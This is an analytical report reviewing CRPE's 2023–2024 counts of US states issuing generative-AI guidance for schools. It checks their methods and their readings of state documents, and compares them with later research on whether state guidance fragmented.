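# CRPE's reviews of US state guidance on generative AI in schools, 2023–2024

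## The three reviews: how CRPE counted and what it found

Between July 2023 and March 2024, the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), a research centre at Arizona State University, published three short reviews of how US state education departments, the agencies that oversee public schools, were responding to generative AI. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or audio on request. CRPE wanted to know which departments had told schools how to handle these tools and what they had said. Its count of states with published advice rose from none to two to five over the three reviews. The count of two appeared with a larger figure, 13, which means something different.

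Paul T. Hill founded CRPE at the University of Washington in 1993 to study how public oversight and funding could coexist with effective schools. For two decades the centre focused on the "portfolio strategy", under which a city's leaders oversee a varied set of autonomous public schools and parents choose among them. It moved to Arizona State in 2022. CRPE says it runs on public and private grants. An older list of backers in Ballotpedia's *Center on Reinventing Public Education*, from the University of Washington years, includes the Gates, Walton and Dell foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the US Department of Education. CRPE was still acknowledging Walton support in 2024. It ended its first two AI reviews by urging states to act, so it wanted the counts to be higher than they were.

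### Who decides what in American schools

States hold nearly unlimited legal authority over public schools, which courts have repeatedly affirmed, but in practice they delegate much of it. Local control, the principle that districts rather than the state decide how to run schools, is "primarily a matter of state policy", according to Education Next's *With Strings Attached*. *Local Control Versus State Obligation*, also in Education Next, says local boards and superintendents make most of the key decisions. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for education law describe a district, or local educational agency (LEA), as the public board or other authority that runs the schools of a city, county or similar area.

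California shows the usual split between state and local control. Its state board approves academic standards, instructional materials and tests, and its education department oversees funding, testing and accountability, as the Orange County Department of Education's *Who helps shape what my child learns in school* explains. Local bodies handle day-to-day matters, and in 46 states they develop the curriculum, according to Ballotpedia's *K12 Education Standards Learning Journey*. Hawaii is the exception. The Hawaii Department of Education's *Hawaii SPP APR Part B FFY 2023* describes the department as both the state agency and the school district, so when it announces something about AI, it is also addressing schools it manages.

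Guidance from a state education department is advice, which districts may ignore. The California Department of Education's *2023 AI Guidance* (2023) has a notice at the top that "compliance with any information or guidance on this page is not mandatory". A mandate is a binding law or rule. *New State AI Policies Released*, CRPE's March 2024 review, gives two examples that were still bills at the time. Tennessee's would require districts to write their own AI policies by that autumn. Kentucky's would require the education department to produce guidelines by July, with compulsory training to follow. A mandate can therefore apply to the department as well as to districts, and a state may be "developing guidance" because its legislature required it to.

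OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and schools' first worry was cheating. A number of districts blocked chatbots and later began to relent, according to the Oregon Department of Education's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in K-12 Classrooms* (2023, revised edition). Most districts had taken no position when CRPE searched their communications in 2023. The US Department of Education published a report on AI and teaching in May of that year, but it was general. *Schools Want Guidance on AI Use in Classrooms* (Klein, 2023) reported a survey in which more than half of state education-technology officials saw a jump in demand for AI guidance and 2 per cent were working on any. *Survey* (Toppo, 2023) describes focus groups that CRPE held in August 2023 with 18 superintendents, principals and senior administrators in five states. These school leaders were tired, and one who had recently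 run remote lessons through the pandemic asked, "Now I have to do AI?", but they were cautiously optimistic about the technology.

### August 2023: a search of 59 websites

Dusseault and Lee (2023) reported the first count in *Review Finds States Are Slow to Give Guidance*. Bree Dusseault, who is CRPE's managing director, and Justin Lee based the article on a search of all 59 state and territory education department websites for policy guidance on AI or notable mentions of it. They do not mention sending the departments a questionnaire or calling them.

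They found no guidance for schools anywhere. Hawaii came closest by calling for a working group to recommend uses of AI and assistive technology in the coming school year. Seven other states had explained whether and how they planned to get involved. Iowa, New York, Rhode Island and Wyoming said that these decisions belonged to districts. The Massachusetts commissioner planned to give his state board information about AI, phones and other devices, and the New Hampshire commissioner had already given his board a presentation on ChatGPT. Idaho officials had started talking to districts. The remaining 51 departments had published nothing about any plans.

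The article also reports that 30 of the 59 departments had made at least one significant reference to AI on their websites since August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. That count includes pages about AI as a school subject, which are different from rules for using a chatbot. Georgia had a three-course AI sequence dating from 2021, and Arkansas had adopted one in 2020. Florida had approved a curriculum framework, and South Carolina was collecting comments on draft standards. Even if Hawaii and all seven states with a stated position are among the 30, at least 22 of the 51 departments with "no plans" are too.

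CRPE's count of zero was correct when Dusseault and Lee wrote it, but Oregon's guidance made it out of date within weeks. A library record dates their article's publication in The 74, an education news site, to 26 July 2023, and CRPE reposted it on its own site on 2 August. Oregon's education department dates version 1.0 of its guidance to August 2023, and the department's *ODE Digital Learning Fall 2023 Newsletter* (2023) gives the same month. CRPE had therefore finished searching before the guidance existed. Toppo is slightly wrong to report that no state offered such help "last summer", because that was true in July but not in August.

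### October 2023: an enquiry to 51 departments

For the second review, CRPE asked the education departments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., for an update on their approach to AI guidance, rather than relying on websites alone as it had before. CRPE's *AI Is Already Disrupting Education, but Only 13 States Are Offering Guidance* (2023) came out on 31 October.

California and Oregon had published official guidance, and 11 states were developing it. Another 21 had described their approach and did not plan to issue guidance in the foreseeable future. The remaining 17 had not replied, and CRPE could find no public official guidance from them. The four groups add up to 51, but their date is less certain. CRPE labelled its map September 2023, while Toppo gives the figures "as of mid-October". CRPE's text mentions a presidential order of 30 October but still lists Maine's guidance as due in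 October, so CRPE was evidently updating the text around an older set of answers.

The title is wrong on a plain reading, because only two states were offering guidance. CRPE reached 13 by adding the 11 that were working on it. The body of the article uses more careful wording, such as "published or in the works". CRPE counted a state among the 11 if it planned official guidance, had a mandate to produce it, or was already giving guidance informally. States in the last group were arguably offering guidance, which partly supports the title, but CRPE does not say how many there were, so readers can't work out the correct number.

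The vagueness of "informal guidance" also makes it unclear which states belong among the 21 without plans. Several of them were handing out resources, running training or referring districts to outside bodies such as the International Society for Technology in Education, and CRPE does not explain how resources differ from informal guidance. The 21 states were also at different stages. The Kansas department had not discussed the subject, while Colorado and Montana were waiting for instructions from lawmakers or a state board. Illinois had no guidance, but a new state law was setting up a task force on generative AI. CRPE writes near the end that all 21 "have not entered the conversation yet", which understates what Illinois had done.

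North Carolina does not fit at all. CRPE writes that North Carolina and Vermont respect districts' power to decide "but are still developing guidance to inform their actions". Axios' *How states are guiding schools to think about AI* lists the 11 states in that category: Arizona, Connecticut, Maine, Mississippi, Nebraska, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Vermont, Virginia and Washington. The list includes Vermont but not North Carolina. North Carolina had not published guidance, and it had presumably replied, since CRPE quotes its department at some length, so the only group left is the states with no plans. Moving it would give 12 states developing guidance and 20 without plans, and the number in the title would have to be 14. Outsiders cannot check the replies to settle this, because CRPE released only a summary, according to Government Technology's *Research Center Advises States*.

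A larger slip is the claim that "the majority of states" still had no plans for AI-specific strategies or guidance in the 2023–24 school year. Twenty-one of 51 is 41 per cent. It becomes a majority only as a share of the 34 departments whose position CRPE knew (62 per cent), or if the 17 that did not reply are counted as having no plans. Failure to reply is poor evidence of that, since a department may leave an email unanswered for many reasons. Some of the 17 may have had a draft, so the 11 is best read as a minimum.

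### March 2024: five states

The third review, which District Administration credits to Dusseault alone, reports that three more states had joined California and Oregon: North Carolina, West Virginia and Washington. Unlike the earlier reviews, it mostly compares the guidance from North Carolina and West Virginia, the two CRPE considered most substantial. It does not describe a new search or enquiry, and it gives no new figures for states with work in progress, states without plans or states that had not replied. Marketplace's *States and schools are learning how to manage AI in education* (2024) introduced an interview with Dusseault on 12 March by reporting five states with official policies and "about a dozen more in the works". Her review also counts five states, but it does not include the figure of a dozen.

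The review also misstates CRPE's own earlier result. It opens by saying that in October only California and Oregon had provided guidance, "while 13 other states planned to release similar guidance". The October figure was 11 other states, or 13 including California and Oregon. The new sentence counts those two states twice, which implies a total of 15. The October title probably contributed to the mistake, since readers who remember "13 states" and "two states" as separate findings are likely to add them together.

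Of the next three states to publish guidance, only Washington had been on CRPE's October list of states developing it. CRPE had described North Carolina as developing guidance but counted it in a different group, and did not mention West Virginia in the October text.

### Why the first two counts do not make a trend

In October CRPE called the 13 states "a significant development since August", when its scan had found nothing. But the two reviews used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable.

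| | August 2023 | October 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Website search | Enquiry to departments | Not described |
| Departments covered | 59 | 51 | Not stated |
| Published guidance | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Developing guidance | No such category | 11 | Not counted |
| No plans | 51 had published none | 21 reported none | Not counted |
| No reply | Does not apply | 17 | Does not apply |

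The number 51 appears in both reviews by coincidence. In August, 51 of the 59 departments had published nothing about their plans. In October, CRPE left out the eight territory departments and asked the remaining 51. The figures "51 without plans" and "21 without plans" therefore could not be compared directly even if the two categories matched.

The first review's website search and the October enquiry are not directly comparable, because a search finds only what a department has posted, while an enquiry also picks up what it intends to do. Connecticut told CRPE that it would first consult teacher unions, superintendents' groups and school leaders, and a department can spend months at that stage without posting anything. Of the 11 states developing guidance in October, ten had been among the 51 with no published plans in the first review. The exception was New York, which had said in the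 summer that such decisions were local. CRPE's data don't show whether each of the ten took up the subject in September or was already working on it in July, when nobody had asked.

Oregon and California suggest that there is much truth in the second explanation. In July, CRPE found no published plans from either state's education department. Oregon then published its guidance in August, and the California Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates California's to September. Government Technology reports that Oregon's guide is 11 pages long and California's is 19. At least one of the departments had very likely started work when CRPE looked at its website.

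Hawaii moved in the opposite direction, and a reader following CRPE's categories would wrongly conclude that it had lost interest. In the first review, it was the only department that had raised AI in a policy context. In the second, it was not among the two departments that had published guidance or the 11 that were working on it, so it had either reported no plans or not replied. Yet Civil Beat's *Hawaii teachers face daunting task addressing AI use in classrooms* (2023) reported in December that the department, though it had no finalised guidance, intended to issue guidelines requiring students to credit AI tools and was preparing optional courses for teachers.

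The row for published guidance is much more reliable. CRPE could find a document on a department's website either by searching or by asking the department, and the dates of the Oregon and California documents confirm that the rise from zero to two really happened between the first review and the second. The later rise to five is based on three more documents that anyone could read.

Even that row depends on what CRPE accepted as guidance. Dusseault told Axios that the centre had defined it "pretty broadly", to include any official statement of what AI is or how it might apply to the classroom. Yet CRPE left Virginia out of the five in March, although the state was on the October list of 11, its governor had since issued an executive order on AI in education, and the March review quotes from "Virginia's guidelines". The most likely reason is that the order came from the governor, not the education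 department, though CRPE never states such a rule. Under Dusseault's definition, the March count could as easily have been six.

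## What the state documents said, and how CRPE read them

In October 2023, CRPE described the documents from Oregon and California and judged that the emerging guidance was broad and avoided regulatory language. That description is accurate. In March 2024, CRPE compared North Carolina's guidance with West Virginia's and predicted that approaches to AI in schools would fragment. The comparison finds real differences of emphasis but exaggerates them, and it treats a passage that West Virginia adapted from a national toolkit as evidence of the state's own philosophy.

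### Oregon and California

According to CRPE, Oregon's guide emphasized equity most and included a table of strategies for dealing with AI's possible effects on it. It also covered data privacy, ways generative AI could support students and teachers, and points for districts to consider when writing policy. Axios' *Oregon schools issue guidance on artificial intelligence* (2023) adds that the guide discussed school operations such as scheduling. The headings in the Oregon Department of Education's revised edition match this description, and the policy section's heading is a question about what districts "might" consider.

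In California's guidance, CRPE picked out bias, the evaluation of AI systems, and computer science in the curriculum. All three are prominent in the California Department of Education's text. The department urges teachers to discuss how biased data can lead AI systems to discriminate, and argues that teaching every student about AI could bring under-represented groups into technical careers. It lists seven steps for districts choosing a product. Five are checks on compliance with privacy law, security, the transparency of the algorithm, how long the system keeps student data, and accessibility. The other two are to involve parents, students and staff in the evaluation and to keep monitoring the product afterwards. Tech & Learning's *4 Lessons From California's Teaching with AI Guidance* reports that the department's computer science coordinator, Katherine Goyette, helped write the guidance,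 which makes the emphasis on computing unsurprising.

The guidance is worded as mildly as CRPE said. Districts "may wish to consider" the seven steps, and the firmest wording concerns federal privacy laws that districts must follow anyway. The notice that compliance is voluntary cites a section of the state's Education Code, so the department probably had a legal reason for the mild wording.

Neither of CRPE's summaries mentions cheating, which had been schools' first worry about ChatGPT. California's guidance mentions plagiarism only as one of several topics to discuss with students. When the Oregon Department of Education updated its guide in spring 2025, it listed concerns about plagiarism among the new material, so the original guide probably contained little about it.

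California and Oregon have since devoted more space to academic integrity. In January 2026, the California Department of Education's *Release of California Artificial Intelligence in Education Guidance* (2026) announced a replacement for the 2023 text. The department's *Guidance for the Safe and Effective Use of Artificial Intelligence* has separate chapters on academic integrity and data privacy. The third version of the Oregon Department of Education's guidance comes with a handout on academic integrity and has a new section on "cognitive offloading", the risk that students leave their thinking to the software.

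### Plagiarism

The sharpest contrast in the March 2024 review concerns plagiarism. CRPE called North Carolina's stance "particularly innovative". The state's education department argued that people would soon assume AI had a part in any piece of writing, and that it was short-sighted to treat every use as cheating. It recommended a red-yellow-green scale to show how much AI each task allowed. CRPE wrote that West Virginia's language included "punitive measures", and gave as an example a rule that students and staff must not copy from any source, including generative AI, without prior approval and documentation.

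The quoted rule contains no punishment. It also tells teachers to be clear about when students may use AI and to redesign assignments to make plagiarism harder. The penalties are on a different page of the West Virginia Department of Education's *Guidance, Considerations, & Intentions for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where the department cites the state board's existing conduct policy. Under that policy, a student who misuses technology or cheats might face anything from a call to a parent to detention.

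West Virginia was therefore applying existing penalties to AI use, which was the purpose of the whole document. Erika Klose, one of the officials responsible, said in an interview for Klein's (2024) *Districts Are Hungry for AI Guidance. Here's How One State Crafted It* that the state already had "a lot of policies and safeguards in place" and wanted AI use to fit them. The department's legal office was one of five that worked on the text, according to Klose's (2024) presentation to state legislators, *AI-Guidance and Support to Counties*.

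The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *North Carolina Generative AI Implementation Recommendations and Considerations for PK-13 Public Schools* (2024) also includes a permission rule, in a sample amendment to a school's integrity policy. Students must ask the teacher whether an assignment allows AI, share their conversation with the tool, and disclose how they used it. Skipping these steps counts as an academic integrity violation. This is the November 2024 edition, ten versions after the original, but the department's change log does not list the sample as an addition, so the version CRPE reviewed probably included it.

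On plagiarism, the two states differ mostly in tone. Both want students to get permission to use AI and to disclose their use, and both allow for consequences. Their practical advice to teachers is also similar. West Virginia shows how to replace a vocabulary exercise that ChatGPT could finish in seconds, and North Carolina does the same for an essay question on the Second World War. Both warn against relying on software that claims to detect AI writing. North Carolina goes further in asking teachers to reconsider what cheating is, as CRPE rightly noticed. In April 2024, the state's education department replaced the coloured scale that CRPE had admired with a continuum from AI-free to "AI empowered" assignments.

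The rule that CRPE quoted from West Virginia's guidance also appears almost word for word in Utah's. Boser and Hensley (2026) quote the Utah version in *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance*; it has "should not" where West Virginia has "shall not". Delaware's guidance shares a phrase about redesigning assignments. The common source is evidently TeachAI, an initiative of Code.org, Khan Academy and other education organisations, which published a guidance toolkit for schools in 2023. West Virginia credits TeachAI. CRPE had praised the toolkit in October as more in-depth than anything a state had produced. In March it noted that both states relied on outside expertise, but it did not connect this with the passage it quoted. Boser and Hensley, who work at the Learning Agency, an education consultancy, present Utah's version as a model and call it "clear and straightforward", whereas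 CRPE read West Virginia's nearly identical wording as a sign of a punitive approach.

### AI literacy

AI literacy means knowing how AI tools work, what they get wrong and how to use them responsibly. North Carolina wanted schools to teach it in every subject and grade, and CRPE noted that the state's guidance devoted four pages to it, with separate advice for different age groups. According to CRPE, West Virginia limited its curriculum recommendations to computer science and to career and technical education.

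The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's guidance supports the first half of this. Under it, young children learn about AI through activities such as simple coding and talking about voice assistants, without using chatbots. Middle-school students can use tools that a teacher supervises. From age 13, students may use general chatbots such as ChatGPT if the school and their parents agree.

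"Limiting" is too strong a word for West Virginia. The West Virginia Department of Education recommends AI literacy "in addition to computer science instruction". It proposes that the most basic way to teach AI literacy is through computational thinking, which includes breaking a problem into parts and working out a step-by-step solution. State policy already requires computer science for all students throughout their schooling, so AI literacy taught only through computing would still reach everyone. Klein reported that the department also published teaching resources for computer science "and other classes". Still, West Virginia's discussion of what to teach is mostly about computing, and the state has nothing like North Carolina's plan by age. One likely reason is that Klose coordinates science and computer science for the department.

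The two states also define AI literacy in the same words, again from TeachAI. Next to its definition, West Virginia quotes and credits a passage from California's 2023 guidance on why students should know how AI produces its answers. These borrowings matter for CRPE's prediction because states were already drawing on shared text in early 2024.

### Parental permission and risk

CRPE reported that West Virginia "will require" parental permission for all students under 18 who use AI tools, while North Carolina had no such restriction. This is the clearest of the three differences, though it is less definite than it appears.

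The West Virginia Department of Education writes that schools must obtain explicit permission for students under 18. But the sentence appears in a list of "considerations" about products such as ChatGPT, after a reminder to review each product's terms and conditions. It could be a new state rule or a warning about what vendors already require. Klein took it as a reminder to districts. CRPE stresses later in the review that these documents are only guidance, which is hard to reconcile with its phrase "will require".

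The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction now recommends parental notification and consent as the default for student tools, though it leaves the decision to each district. The department began adding the section with this advice in March 2024, so CRPE was probably right about the text it had read. Within months, North Carolina's guidance had gone from not addressing the matter to making a recommendation, which is still weaker than the requirement it was compared with.

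CRPE was also right that West Virginia wrote more about risk. Three pages under the heading "Prohibited Use of AI Tools" forbid, among other things, using AI to impersonate someone for bullying and using it to monitor teachers in their classrooms. Other entries, such as overreliance and societal bias, are dangers rather than uses that can be prohibited, but "prohibited" and "shall not" are still regulatory language. CRPE's October judgement was true of the first two documents but not of West Virginia's, which came three months later.

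### A close reading and a systematic count

CRPE published no coding scheme, such as a list of questions to ask of each document, and no test for deciding which states' guidance was the most "substantial". It also left Washington, the other newcomer in March, out of the comparison. Close reading can pick up tone and the exact wording of a rule, which a tally misses. But a reader without fixed questions can easily compare a strict passage in one document with a permissive passage in another. If CRPE had asked whether each of the two states requires students to get a teacher's permission to use AI, it would probably have found that both do.

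*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) uses the opposite method. It analyses the latest guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico, 36 documents totalling 1,539 pages. Two of the researchers read three documents together to settle on a list of topics, then separately recorded which topics each of the 36 documents addressed. They agreed 86.3 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.73, on a measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call a kappa of 0.73 substantial agreement.

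After resolving their disagreements, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, check the results. It flagged 145 of 1,080 entries, and the researchers accepted its corrections to 60, about one in 18 of all entries. This procedure is much more transparent than CRPE's. The first author has an interest in the subject, having helped write Washington's guidance, which is among those that other states cite most.

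| Topic | Share of the 36 documents that address it |
|---|---|
| Data privacy | 97% |
| Academic integrity | 97% |
| Bias in algorithms | 97% |
| Training for staff | 92% |
| Equal access to AI | 86% |
| Preparation for work | 86% |
| Redesign of assessments | 75% |
| Deepfakes | 50% |
| Funding | 47% |
| Rural communities | 42% |
| AI companions | 22% |
| Tribal communities | 14% |

The 97 per cent figure covers every document except New Jersey's, which is three pages long. States agree much more on general topics than on particular groups of students. For example, most documents mention equal access to AI, but fewer than half discuss the rural communities that may lack it.

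A yes in this table does not show how much a state wrote about a topic. Hawaii's two pages of guidance and Illinois's 408 both count as addressing privacy and academic integrity. The coding also does not capture the differences that interested CRPE. Memon and colleagues gave North Carolina and West Virginia the same answer on 25 of the 28 yes/no questions. The two states differ only on whether the guidance directly addresses students, whether it addresses IT staff, and whether it discusses rural communities. Both get a yes for academic integrity and privacy, regardless of what they tell schools to do about either.

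### Did state guidance fragment?

CRPE expected "state-based variation and potential fragmentation" in how districts used AI. It suggested that within a few years, teachers in different states might face different expectations and get different amounts of training, and their students would learn very different things about AI.

The California School Boards Association's *Common themes emerge among states' guidance on AI in education* finds that the state documents share an emphasis on AI literacy, staff training and equity, and on AI as an aid to people rather than a replacement. Memon and colleagues found no link between the topics a state covered and its spending per student or its politics. The only demographic link they found was that states discussing tribal communities had more Native students. Tests on only 36 documents can miss moderate effects, but they would probably have detected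 a strong split between rich and poor states or between red and blue ones.

States also share sources. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI, as many as cite the US Department of Education. Wyoming uses TeachAI's template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapt it. Memon and colleagues counted 88 nearly identical sentences and 6,239 shared ten-word sequences between the states' text and TeachAI's. The second count is so large partly because the sequences overlap, so a copied passage of 100 words yields 91 of them. States copy from each other as well. North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI, which North Carolina had adapted from an outside organisation, AI for Education.

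Beyond this common core, the sources vary widely. Two-thirds of the 328 sources that Memon and colleagues identified appear in only one state's guidance, and on average, two states share about one in eight of the sources that either cites. Neighbouring states are no more alike in their sources than distant ones. States that cite different sources may still give the same advice, but the variation shows that they did not all reissue one document.

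It is harder to tell whether the rules themselves have diverged, because nobody has compared them systematically. They are most likely to have diverged on consent, where North Carolina and West Virginia still differ. On cheating, the problem seems to be that there are too few rules. Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, reports that the education news site Chalkbeat reviewed the states' guidance and found few concrete strategies for preventing or detecting it. She describes an English teacher who paid for detection software herself, the kind of tool that North Carolina and West Virginia both warn against. Boser and Hensley had already made a similar complaint in January 2026. They wrote that most states tell districts to update their integrity policies without suggesting what to put in them, and that most treat privacy in a "cursory"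 way, naming the federal laws but leaving schools to work out how they apply to AI.

These criticisms are compatible with the 97 per cent figures, since a document can address cheating without helping a teacher deal with it. They also suggest a different kind of fragmentation from the one CRPE had in mind. If state guidance is similar because it is general, each district must fill in the details, and two districts in the same state may differ more than two states' documents do. A 2026 Gallup survey cited by Memon and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of teachers had received any formal guidance on AI from their school's administrators. No study of state documents can confirm or refute what CRPE forecast about classrooms.

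## What CRPE asked states to do, and the case for leaving it to districts

CRPE wanted state education departments to publish advice on AI quickly, and warned that AI's effects on students would otherwise be uneven and unfair. Many state officials replied that these decisions belonged to districts. Most of the objections were to binding rules, but CRPE was asking for advice that districts could ignore, so the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. By 2026 most states had published advice, and a few legislatures had required districts to write AI policies. CRPE has still not shown that AI use is fairer, or that students learn more, where a state has given guidance.

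### The proposals of 2023

In August 2023, Dusseault and Lee gave departments five things to consider. They could set guardrails against bias in AI systems, issue guidance that anticipated unequal access among students, and train teachers and school leaders to adapt to the new tools. They could also plan how to measure whether AI helped students learn, and weigh the pros and cons of tools that might cut teachers' workload by automating routine tasks. Dusseault and Lee hoped states would have something ready before the 2023–24 school year. They did not rank the five proposals or estimate their costs.

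The October review put speed first. CRPE wrote that states had a responsibility to "lead quickly" and a unique power to bring people together and make schools' approaches coherent. It suggested Japan as a model, where the education ministry had published provisional guidance, was studying how selected schools used it, and was amending it as needed. This was a good answer to officials who felt they did not know enough to write anything, since provisional guidance can be useful even if parts of it are wrong.

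Japan did roughly what CRPE described, but slowly. The education ministry, MEXT, released its first version in July 2023. It allowed limited use, urged special caution with children under 13, and planned school trials for that autumn, according to The Decoder's *Japan allows limited use of AI in schools*. The second version, MEXT's *Guideline for the Use of Generative AI in Elementary and Secondary Education* (2024), came out 17 months later. It includes case studies from the pilot schools as reference material. But the preface attributes the revision to a study group's discussions and to advances in technology, so it is unclear how much the trials changed the advice.

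Japan also left much to local decision-makers. Its guideline neither bans nor requires AI in schools. In an English summary, MEXT (2025) wrote that local boards of education should take the lead and that uniform bans or mandates were "not desirable".

### The argument, step by step

CRPE argued that states should issue guidance because districts wanted help, the federal government was slow to provide it, and the effects of AI would otherwise be uneven and inequitable.

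For the first step, CRPE relied on its August 2023 focus groups, whose 18 participants together oversaw nearly 70 schools. They wanted guidance from states, universities and even the AI industry, according to CRPE's *Just Slow It All Down* (2023). Most were not ready to write rules on how staff and students could use the technology, and one refused to try because they had no idea what such a policy should contain. None had mapped out training for staff. But many thought their existing plagiarism policies could deal with cheating, and they were relatively unworried about student safety and data privacy. They were therefore not asking for help with everything states later wrote about.

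Eighteen people are too few to show what most American school leaders wanted, but other evidence points the same way. An official at Oregon's education department told Toppo that educators had asked the department for guidance and training. CRPE then interviewed dozens of district leaders for *We Can't Blow It* and reported that they badly needed federal, state and local support. The education magazine Kappan describes interviews with 36 school and district leaders in late 2023. Their wishes fell into four groups, one of which was guidance for their decisions about AI. This step of the argument is sound, though the leaders did not insist that the help come from the state.

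The second step was also true when CRPE wrote it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the US Department of Education a year to develop resources on AI, and CRPE expected a toolkit in the spring at the earliest. Federal policy has since become a different kind of obstacle. According to a list of AI policies by the Education Commission of the States, which advises state policymakers, an executive order of December 2025 aims to stop states from enacting AI laws that conflict with White House policy, and encourages agencies to consider making grants conditional on states not enacting them. The order threatens mandates more than voluntary advice.

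The argument depended most on its third step, which had the least support. Dusseault and Lee defended it by analogy with the pandemic. CRPE had followed schools through three years of the pandemic and found that states often held back from giving guidance in a crisis, when districts most needed it. A handful of states had done better by steering federal relief money towards practices that would make schooling more equal. Dusseault and Lee wrote that in Connecticut, one of these states, spending on evidence-based strategies had helped to raise attendance.

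The analogy is weak because Connecticut was directing money towards methods already supported by evidence. In 2023 states had no comparable evidence about AI in classrooms, and CRPE did not propose funding to accompany the guidance. Dusseault and Lee also gave no attendance figures and did not compare Connecticut with states that had given no guidance. The focus groups provided one relevant anecdote, in which a high school leader had found that some students did not understand ChatGPT at all while others were paying for it.

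No state had AI guidance in July 2023, and the first two guidance documents were only weeks old in October, so data on their outcomes could not yet have existed. It would have been more accurate for CRPE to describe its claim as a forecast.

Later surveys suggest that CRPE was right to expect uneven use. *How State Policy Can Help Teachers Use AI Well*, an article by seven CRPE staff members for the National Association of State Boards of Education, cites a national survey from 2023–24. Suburban, low-poverty and majority-white districts were about twice as likely to train teachers in AI as urban, rural or high-poverty ones. The article also reports that the gap between high-income and low-income teenagers in using AI for school doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 24 percentage points. Over the same period, the number of states and territories with guidance rose from zero to 35. The gap might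 have grown even more without the guidance, but these figures are not evidence that guidance narrows it.

### The case for leaving it to districts

Montana, Iowa, North Dakota and Wyoming told CRPE in 2023 that they deferred to districts or pointed to local policies. A spokesperson for Iowa's department had said that academic expectations, honesty and the blocking of websites were local decisions. On this view, AI needed no new authority because it raised familiar questions about homework, cheating and software, which district staff were already responsible for answering.

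Montana's constitution gives locally elected trustees "supervision and control" of their schools, within the state's accreditation standards (Montana Board of Public Education, *Board Member Handbook*, 2026).

But states can advise districts without taking decisions away from them, and at least three of the four states that deferred to districts now do. Montana's Office of Public Instruction published its own guidance in October 2025 (*Superintendent Hedalen Announces Release of New AI Guidance for Montana's K–12 Schools*, 2025). Three months later, the state board passed a resolution encouraging districts to use it but did not require them to. The Wyoming Department of Education has published guidance to help districts develop their own AI policies, and North Dakota has guidance too.

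Officials also had practical objections, which they explained most fully in interviews for CRPE's September 2026 report, *Leading Through Uncertainty*, by Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault. Many said they had neither the authority to give districts orders nor the staff to enforce them. One said their state was a local control state, "so we can only offer suggestions". These limits are a good reason not to expect mandates from a state department, but they don't justify giving districts no guidance at all.

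One of the most common fears was that guidance would quickly go out of date. "In six months, everything that I'm saying now could be obsolete," one official told Harrison and colleagues, adding that the agency had therefore kept its guidance very general. Some states instead revise theirs constantly. North Carolina updated its guidance 20 times in the first two years, about once every five weeks. This keeps the state's text current but passes some of the work on to districts. CRPE pointed out in March 2024 that districts have to update their policies when states update their guidance, and a school board cannot do that every five weeks.

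Other departments waited on purpose. One leader described "a deliberate wait, [an] intentional delay" to let schools say what they needed before the agency started "creating PDFs". The Montana Digital Academy, which helped write that state's guidance, calls its own stance "deliberate and observant rather than reactive" in its *MTDA Briefing on Artificial Intelligence*. CRPE argued in 2023 that waiting would make AI's arrival in schools more uneven and leave states with more catching up to do. Montana's guidance came out two years after Oregon's and California's. It would be useful to compare what happened in the three states' schools in the meantime, but CRPE has not done so.

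The focus groups don't clearly support either side. A school leader who doesn't know what to put in a policy would benefit from a state document only if someone at the state knew more, which was far from clear in 2023.

### CRPE's remark about decentralisation

In March 2024, five months after telling states to lead, CRPE wrote that because AI was changing fast, spreading widely and often hard to detect, "decentralization might be the most sensible approach to regulation".

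The two positions are compatible if "regulation" means binding rules. CRPE had not asked for any in October, and a state can publish advice while leaving the rules to districts. The later NASBE article explicitly takes this position, recommending "guardrails rather than mandates" and saying that states "are not the primary implementers".

Still, CRPE conceded a good deal in this remark. In October, it had objected to states that "cede responsibility" to districts, and had warned of "divergent" effects on students. Letting each district make its own rules reliably produces divergence, as CRPE predicted in its March review. Its reason for decentralising, that the technology was moving too fast, was also one that cautious state officials gave for holding back. CRPE did not develop the remark beyond a single sentence or explain how much divergence it was now willing to accept.

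### What CRPE found in 2026

CRPE returned to the subject in March 2026 with a database of 20 "early adopter" states. *States and AI* (Harrison and Dusseault, 2026) reports that 16 had issued guidance, all of it non-binding. Eighteen offered training for educators, 17 worked with outside partners and 11 had pilot projects. The researchers chose states that experts had recommended or that had already acted on AI, so 16 out of 20 is not a national rate. Four states qualified as early adopters without issuing guidance, which suggests that guidance is a poor test of whether a state is acting on AI.

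Harrison and Dusseault suggested that states show a clear commitment to AI, for example through a task force or a dedicated office, and set guardrails for buying products and protecting data. They also wanted states to act as a trusted source of information, allow experiments, and improve access to technology in rural and poorer districts. But they accepted much of what reluctant officials had said. They wrote that most departments could not afford a dedicated AI team and that few could vet products by themselves.

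The September report draws on more sources. Harrison and colleagues surveyed officials in 55 states and territories and received 29 responses from 28 states and territories. They also sent a survey to 100 leaders of partner organisations, nine of whom are included in the analysis. They interviewed 14 agency staff and nine leaders of partner organisations, and used the 20-state database. Altogether the study covers 39 states and territories. The researchers warn that the participants were self-selected and already involved in AI work, so the findings may exaggerate how much states are doing.

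CRPE's main conclusion was that state action had been "largely ad hoc and fragmented". It mostly meant that each state's activities did not add up to a strategy. In March 2024, it had used "fragmentation" to describe differences between states. The bias in the sample makes the finding more believable, since states that ignored the survey are unlikely to be better organised than those that answered. The finding is still a judgement about coherence, and CRPE did not test whether states with a coherent strategy get better results.

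The report's figure of 93 per cent includes both respondents who had communicated a vision for AI in schools and those who "were planning to". All 38 people who answered a question about what helps rated strong leadership by the state agency as very or extremely important, but 29 of them worked for a state agency.

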